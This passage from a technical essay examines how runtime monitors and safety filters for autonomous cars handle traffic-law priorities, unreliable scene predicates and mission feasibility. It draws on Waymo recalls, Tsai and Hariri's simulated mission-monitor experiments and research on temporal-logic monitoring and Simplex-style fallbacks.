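A strict ranking of the rules would give the planner an answer at the intersection, but perhaps a bad one. If keeping a safe distance ranks above avoiding needless braking, the car brakes as hard as it can to end the half-metre violation a fraction of a second sooner, regardless of discomfort or danger from behind. If the order is reversed, the car may follow too closely for as long as it takes to brake gently. A sensible choice needs a tolerance, such as ignoring violations of less than a metre that last less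 than a second. The law does not specify these numbers, so somebody has to choose them.

Waymo's recall shows how much the order matters. A method from legal reasoning, defeasible deontic logic, makes the order explicit. "Deontic" means that it deals with what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. "Defeasible" means that a rule normally applies, but a stronger one can override it. As *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) explains, a theory in this logic consists of facts, rules and a relation that states which rule wins. Suppose the law also lets the driver of the bus wave a car past. Three rules would then apply:

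- r₁: if the bus's signals are active, the car is obliged to stay stopped.
- r₂: if the car is blocking a priority vehicle, it is obliged to move.
- r₃: if the bus driver waves the car past, it is permitted to move.

The right order is r₃ > r₁ > r₂. The cars in the recall behaved as if r₂ were stronger than r₁, and the update reversed that order. Waymo has not said publicly whether its software contains explicit rules of this kind. If it does, an engineer could have found the mistake by reading its list of rules.

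This logic handles exceptions more neatly than a temporal formula does, because engineers only have to add a rule and its rank. To add the wave to the earlier school-bus formula, they would have to rewrite its condition as "signals active and nobody has waved", and again for each new exception. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) cites a project that modelled Queensland's overtaking rules with this logic, and *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) describes how to convert traffic rules step by step. But the logic only determines which duty applies. To check whether a trajectory fulfils that duty over the next few seconds, the filter still needs something like temporal logic and reachable sets.

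Engineers must also write down the rules for every place where the car drives. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that duties depend on the scene and the jurisdiction, and uses language models to derive machine-checkable requirements from legal texts. Language models are better suited to this task than to driving, because they can take minutes instead of fractions of a second and a lawyer can read the requirements before any car uses them. If the car derived its rules while driving, a misreading of the law could become part of the filter without anyone having checked it.

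*DriveCombo* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether models can identify which traffic rule takes priority when several apply. In one question, the correct answer under Chinese law is to pull over for an approaching ambulance instead of keeping up with the flow of traffic. A correct answer shows that the model can rank the rules, but a car must also find somewhere to pull over.

### Hand signals and other facts about the scene

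A traffic rule written as a formula is only as reliable as the car's evaluation of its predicates. "If a police officer waves you on, you may pass a red light" is easy to write as a rule that overrides the duty to stop, but it is hard to determine whether the person in the road is a police officer, whether she is waving, and whether she means this car.

*When Stopping Fails* (2026) cites driverless cars that drove through emergency scenes, blocked them or failed to follow police gestures. It also cites a TÜV SÜD review that found certain commercial robotaxis can now respond to traffic police. General-purpose models have done worse. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (2025) tested models that interpret images and text, without training them on gestures, and found that they missed what the gestures meant for traffic, which can also differ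 between countries. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) still judged such models not reliable enough for safety-critical decisions, based on pilot tests with acted and real gestures. Neither result applies to systems that companies have trained for this purpose, and newer models may do better.

Even a school bus's bright, standardised signals can be hidden from a car. In Atlanta, according to Waymo, its car approached a bus from an angle at which the lights and stop sign were not visible. If the software set *signals_active* to false, even a perfect formula would have let the car go. A filter can treat such a predicate as unknown and make the car wait until it has had a clear view, but the car would then also stop for some buses that are merely parked.

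The predicates also have to be extremely accurate. Suppose a car wrongly decides that a school bus's signals are off in one encounter out of 1,000. A fleet with 3,000 encounters a week would then illegally pass three school buses a week, even if its rules and their order were flawless.

### Fixed rules and learned judgement

The case for learned judgement is that legislators wrote traffic law for people, who fill its gaps with common sense. Words such as "generally" and "without a reason" leave room for cases the law doesn't list. If a school bus breaks down with its stop arm out, a filter that strictly applies the rule against passing would keep every car it controls waiting until the bus is towed. A human driver would see the bus driver at the open bonnet and no children around, and edge past. Engineers can add an exception for broken-down buses, but other cases will arise that they haven't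 anticipated.

However, a planner that learns judgement from people also learns their bad habits. In the January case in Austin, four human drivers passed the bus while the Waymo car was waiting for an answer. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* gives this implicit learning from data as the main reason automated vehicles break the law. Retraining is another risk. Waymo's cars already had the features for priority vehicles before August 2025, and the trouble began only when a new release changed the predictions these features relied on. A fixed rule about school buses in a separate filter would not have changed with the release.

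The two kinds of mistake also differ in severity. A car that waits needlessly behind a bus delays people for a few minutes, while a car that goes when it shouldn't may kill a child. This is a reason to let a learned model make the car wait at any time, but override a fixed rule only with strong evidence. That arrangement would suit school buses and red lights better than minor rules such as the ban on crossing a solid line, because a car that needed strong evidence to pass every parked van would obstruct traffic.

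The remote assistant in Michigan had more authority than this, because a single "No" was enough to send the car past the bus. Waymo could require a second person to confirm such an answer, or let the car go only after its cameras have had a clear view of a folded stop arm. But a second person would see the same camera images, so both could miss a stop arm that is hard to see.

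## Routes and missions: when a safe car fails its task

A car can avoid every collision, stay on the road, obey every traffic law and still fail to do what it set out to do. On the trip to the hospital with a stop at the pharmacy, the learned planner can ruin the trip in three ways without a single dangerous moment:

- It can skip a required stop, so that the passenger arrives without her medicine.
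- It can enter a restricted zone, such as a street that the city has closed for a market.
- It can choose a detour that needs more energy or time than the car has left.

Self-driving cars have already entered restricted zones on real roads. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes 13 cases from April and May 2026. According to the recall notice, the software failed to recognise the zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A closed lane is often empty, so a filter that checks only distances would be unlikely to keep a car out of it. In November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo issued another recall over closed freeway lanes. The company reported no collisions or injuries in those cases, but California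 had already barred its cars from freeways.

After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic in San Francisco's Presidio. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that some lost power and needed towing. Waymo told Gazetteer SF (*Take me Waymo, I'm home*) that unplanned road closures had contributed to the congestion. One driver was stuck for two hours. If a robotaxi's computers, sensors and air conditioning draw 3 kilowatts, they use 6 kilowatt-hours in that time, enough to drive about 30 kilometres. A stationary car passes every collision check while it uses up the charge it needs to get back to the depot.

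### Checking a command against the rest of the trip

Tsai and Hariri propose a monitor that checks the mission as well as the car's immediate safety. They describe a mission by four things:

φ = (C, G, R, T)

C is the set of required checkpoints, G the goal, R the set of restricted regions and T the remaining fuel budget. The monitor tracks the car's physical state x and a progress state z, which records the checkpoints visited and the fuel left.

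The platform-safe set S_p contains the states in which the distance to other objects, the time to collision and the margin to the road edge all exceed fixed minimums. The mission-feasible set S_m contains the combinations of x and z from which the car can still complete the mission. A command is admissible only if it keeps the car in both sets, so the joint admissible set is

A = S_p ∩ S_m

The monitor tests each command by simulating what would follow from it:

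1. The planner proposes a command u.
2. The monitor predicts the car's next physical state under u.
3. It updates the progress state, for instance by ticking off a checkpoint or deducting fuel.
4. If the predicted state is outside A, the monitor rejects the command, and a fallback keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.
5. Otherwise, the monitor repeats the prediction from the new state, up to a horizon of H steps. If every step passes, the car carries out the command.

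Suppose the car has 9 kilometres of range left. The pharmacy is 2 kilometres away on city streets, and the hospital is another 3. To avoid a queue, the planner proposes taking the motorway, where the next exit is 4 kilometres away. From that exit, it is 3 kilometres back to the pharmacy and 3 more to the hospital, or 10 in all. The car cannot turn round on the ramp, so once it enters, it can no longer complete the trip.

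A collision filter would accept the command because the ramp is clear. A monitor that only checks whether the mission has already failed would also accept it, because the car still has range and has not missed a stop. Tsai and Hariri's monitor would reject it if its horizon reaches the ramp and its feasibility test includes the remaining distance. The start of the ramp is the last point at which the car can avoid failing its mission, similar to the last point at which it can brake for a stopped van.

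### 108 missions with faulty commands

Tsai and Hariri tested the monitor in highway-env, a lightweight traffic simulator to which they added missions. They injected faults into the planner's commands near checkpoints, at the edges of restricted zones and where the fuel budget was tight. The faults ranged from approaching a checkpoint slightly late to missing it altogether. Some persisted, while others partly cleared up. They ran each method 108 times, using the same traffic, layouts and faults for all methods.

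The Simplex baseline was adapted from Simplex-Drive. ORCA is a collision-avoidance algorithm that chooses velocities on the assumption that others will also make room.

| Method | Successful missions | Faults detected | Restricted-zone violations | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44% | 0% | 31% | 0 |
| Simplex, platform only | 44% | 0% | 31% | 1.4 |
| ORCA | 40% | 0% | 41% | 49.6 |
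| Prediction, platform only | 48% | 0% | 31% | 2.8 |
| Mission check of the current state | 44% | 41% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Prediction, platform and mission | 73% | 59% | 15% | 5.4 |

The full monitor roughly halved the restricted-zone violations. Without any filter, 44% of missions succeeded, and the monitor prevented about half of the remaining failures. The 95% confidence intervals are about 9 percentage points either way, so the gain in success is too large to be due to chance, but the differences among the other methods could be.

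The monitor in the fifth row knew the mission and detected 41% of the faults, but saved no more missions than having no filter. It typically intervened after the mission had become hard or impossible to complete, and then repeatedly slowed the car. Prediction without mission information also helped little. The improvement came only when the monitor had both.

Tsai and Hariri also replaced the rule-based planner with a neural network trained on highway driving by reinforcement learning. In 36 runs per method, 28% of missions succeeded with the network alone, 25% with a platform-level Simplex filter and 75% with the mission monitor. The rule-based planner with the same monitor also reached 75%. The network had not been trained on these missions, so its poor result without the monitor was expected. The test shows that the monitor can work with a learned planner, but not how often a planner trained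 for missions would need it.

### How far ahead to look

The next table shows how the horizon affected the monitor. The last two columns come from separate runs without injected faults. A false rejection is the rejection of a command that would have kept the mission feasible.

| Horizon in steps | Success with faults | Fallbacks per run with faults | False rejections | Success without faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
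| 1 | 52% | 16.8 | 1% | 83% |
| 2 | 54% | 15.4 | 2% | 67% |
| 4 | 72% | 5.2 | 8% | 83% |
| 6 | 73% | 5.5 | 11% | 67% |
| 8 | 73% | 5.5 | 2% | 100% |

With a horizon of one or two steps, the monitor acted too late to save many missions, even though it detected future infeasibility in 97% of cases with one step and only 75% with eight. A high detection rate is therefore not enough to recommend a monitor, because it can detect a lost mission very reliably after the car has passed its exit.

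Tsai and Hariri consider four steps the best compromise. At that setting, the monitor rejected about one acceptable command in twelve. The false-rejection rates are too erratic to show whether four steps is best, since they rise to 11% and then fall to 2%. The success rates without faults are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each row is based on only six runs.

### What the comparison leaves open

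The Simplex baseline had no information about the mission, so it could not detect mission faults such as a skipped checkpoint. The zero in the table follows from that design and did not need an experiment. It does not reveal a flaw in the Simplex architecture, because Tsai and Hariri's own system also combines an untrusted planner, a monitor and a fallback, with a larger state and a longer list of requirements.

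The test also favours the new monitor because the three types of fault concern checkpoints, restricted zones and the budget, which are what the monitor checks. On a real street, a planner could also take the passenger to the wrong hospital, and the monitor would approve this if the wrong address were in G. The 108 runs used only three random seeds and three checkpoint layouts, so they are less independent than the confidence intervals assume. Prediction is also easier in a simple simulator than in a city, where a junction may take one minute or ten to cross.

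Tsai and Hariri analysed 30 failed runs that used their monitor. The fallback stepped in during all 30 but did not prevent failure. Detection was late or absent in only nine, while 21 of the runs took place in dense traffic. In 24, the car also failed on platform safety, so most of these were not cases of a safe car failing its task. Without such a breakdown for the other methods, it is impossible to tell in how many of their failed missions the car drove safely.

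Those 24 runs are 22% of the total. The monitor checks platform safety at every predicted step, but the Simplex induction requires a proof connecting those checks to what the fallback can do, and there is none. Slowing down in a lane does not bring the car closer to a checkpoint it has missed, and it may not keep the car safe in dense traffic.

### Computing whether the mission is still possible

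The test for S_m is the hardest part to get right, and research on temporal logic offers ways to do it. The hospital trip could have this formula, with times in minutes:

F[0,20] pharmacy ∧ F[20,40] hospital ∧ G[0,40] ¬closed_street

F means "at some time in this interval", and G means "throughout this interval". The car must therefore reach the pharmacy in the first 20 minutes, be at the hospital at some time in the next 20, and never enter the closed street.

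A monitor first has to keep track of what remains to be done. *A temporal logic-based planning and execution monitoring framework for unmanned aircraft systems* (Doherty, Kvarnström and Heintz, 2009) describes a monitor that did this on an unmanned helicopter. The monitor rewrites the formula after each observation, leaving only the unfinished part. Once the car has been to the pharmacy, the first condition disappears. If the formula becomes false, the plan has failed. The software can also derive some of the conditions from the plan, so engineers don't have to write them all by hand.

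Rewriting the formula reveals a failure only after it has happened, unless the monitor also has a model of what the vehicle can do. *Model Predictive Monitoring of Dynamic Systems for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2022) adds such a model. It calls the trip so far "feasible" if some sequence of commands could still satisfy the formula, and "violated" if none could. On the motorway ramp, the trip is already violated, minutes before the car runs out of range.

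Yu and colleagues compute the feasible states in advance, working backwards, because searching through all future commands while driving would take too long. At minute 40, a car that has not yet been to the hospital must be there. At minute 39, it must be within a minute's drive of it, and so on back to the start. The program stores a separate set of states for each combination of unfinished tasks, so during the drive the monitor only has to check whether the current state is in the set for the tasks that remain. *Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems* (2025) extends the approach to nested formulas, such as "within ten minutes, arrive somewhere and then stay there for two".

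To work as a filter, the monitor has to look up the state that the proposed command would lead to and reject the command if that state is not feasible. The Simplex induction then also works for missions, with feasible states in place of recoverable ones. A trip that is still feasible at the last deadline must be complete, because no time is left to finish it.

This proof assumes that the model predicts the result of each command exactly. Yu and colleagues' model has no other road users, so it would leave out the traffic around a fireworks display. Engineers can allow for slower traffic, but they can't put an upper limit on how long a jam will last as they can on how hard a car can brake.

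The progress state can also be wrong. *Assumption Monitoring of Temporal Task Planning Using Stream Runtime Verification* describes "silent mission failure", in which the user believes a robot has achieved its goals although the plan's assumptions did not hold. If the positioning system reports that the car is outside the pharmacy when it is one street away, the monitor marks the stop as done and approves the drive to the hospital. The paper's remedy is to monitor the assumptions too, such as whether the position was accurate enough when the car recorded the visit.

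### A mission has no brake

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) states that a filter's guarantee is limited by its model, its assumptions about uncertainty and its safe set. If the state does not include the battery charge, the filter cannot keep the car from running out. Adding the charge is easy, but the filter also needs a useful action to take when it rejects a command. Braking is usually enough to avoid a collision, but there is often no comparable action that would save a mission.

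Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) partly explains why a safe car can fail its task. Schneider proved that a monitor which watches a program and stops it before a violation can enforce only safety properties, which state that something bad never happens. "The car eventually reaches the pharmacy" is not a safety property, because however long the car has been driving, it could still arrive later. "The car reaches the pharmacy within 20 minutes" is one, because after 20 minutes the violation is definite. But Schneider adds that such monitors cannot enforce every safety property. They cannot enforce this deadline, for example, because time keeps passing after the monitor stops the car.

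Braking therefore protects some parts of a mission and not others. A car that stops at the edge of a closed street obeys the restriction. A car that stops to save its battery loses charge more slowly but gets no closer to a charger. A car that stops on the way to a required checkpoint will miss its deadline.

An early extension of Simplex to energy shows how keeping a vehicle safe can end its mission when there is no good default. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) added the battery charge to the state that a surveillance drone's monitor checks. The monitor assumes the planner will give the worst possible commands until the monitor can next intervene, and switches to the fallback if the charge left after that might be too low for landing. If landing takes up to 10% of the charge and the planner could use 2% in that time, the fallback takes over at 12%, lands the drone and aborts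 the mission. The Simplex guarantees covered only collisions and the battery, not the drone's task of repeatedly visiting a set of surveillance points.

The filters also depended on fallbacks running on time. In 104 simulated hours, the drone's fallbacks prevented 109 potential failures, but the drone crashed 34 times because the operating system ran a fallback too late. Desai and colleagues expect a real-time operating system to avoid these crashes.

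Newer filters use a fallback that serves the mission. *Back to Base* (2025) describes a filter that lets a robot explore only while it can still return safely to a reset position, such as a charging station, within a set time. The filter in *Filtering for Liveness* (October 2026) uses a backup controller to guarantee that a vehicle keeps returning to a required region within an allowed time. For a robotaxi, that region could be the charger. The cars in the Presidio might have left earlier with a filter of this kind, but only if it had allowed for roads that were closed without warning.

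*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that steers the planner towards its task instead of waiting to take over. It works with planners that assign a probability to each possible action. The filter removes actions that would make the task impossible and raises the probability of those that lead towards a required place. A parameter sets how strongly it does this, so engineers could keep the push weak while the battery is full and strengthen it as the charge runs down. In tests on 383 small grid worlds, a stronger push made the robot visit the required places more often but earn less of the reward its planner had been trained to earn.

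Anand and colleagues also tried their filter on a simulated lunar lander whose planner landed softly but not necessarily on the pad. A filter that only prevents crashes cannot correct this, because a soft landing next to the pad is safe. Their filter adds the requirement to land on the pad. They illustrate the result with recordings but give no success rate. The method needs a map of which states can follow which, and such a map is much easier to make for a grid than for a city.

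A filter that prevents collisions can itself cause a mission to fail. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three filters on a robot that has to get through a narrow hallway with a moving obstacle. The backup manoeuvre is to retreat into a side pocket. Two of the filters sent the robot back there whenever the obstacle approached, so it never reached the goal. The third, called gatekeeper, got it through and left the planner in control 87.5% of the time, compared with 55.3% and 28.8% for the others. This is probably because gatekeeper checks a longer stretch of the planner's driving at once and can approve a path that ends safely at the goal, while a filter that checks one step at a time only allows steps that keep the retreat open. The percentages are averages from only five trials, but a car that always gives way at a busy junction would have the same problem as the robot that kept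 retreating.

Engineers could apply the idea of Black-Box Simplex to a road trip's route. The monitor would store the last route that passed its check. It would accept a new command only if a conventional route planner could still find a permitted route through the remaining stops within the budget. After a rejection, the car would follow the stored route. In the motorway example, it would stay on the city streets and wait in the queue. Route-finding algorithms are short and well understood, so verifying one is far easier than verifying a learned planner. Tsai and Hariri also name replanning and a stronger fallback as the next steps. The stored route would still depend on the map, and a separate filter would still have to prevent collisions along the way.

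Even a perfect route planner would carry out the mission as written, which may not be what the passenger wants. If she feels worse on the way and asks to go straight to the hospital, the car should skip the pharmacy, but a filter with the old checkpoint list would reject that change. Gazetteer SF quotes Koopman's remark that human drivers "don't just drive" but act as captain of the ship. A taxi driver would hear that the passenger was in pain, which is information a checkpoint list doesn't contain.

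The filter can partly make up for this by asking the passenger before it accepts or rejects the command. A car about to miss a stop usually has a minute to spare for the question, unlike one about to hit a van. Asking the passenger also avoids the backlog that Waymo's remote workers faced in the power cut, because each passenger answers only for her own car. An empty car on its way to the depot has no passenger to ask, so it needs more charge in reserve and a fallback route that does not depend on an answer.
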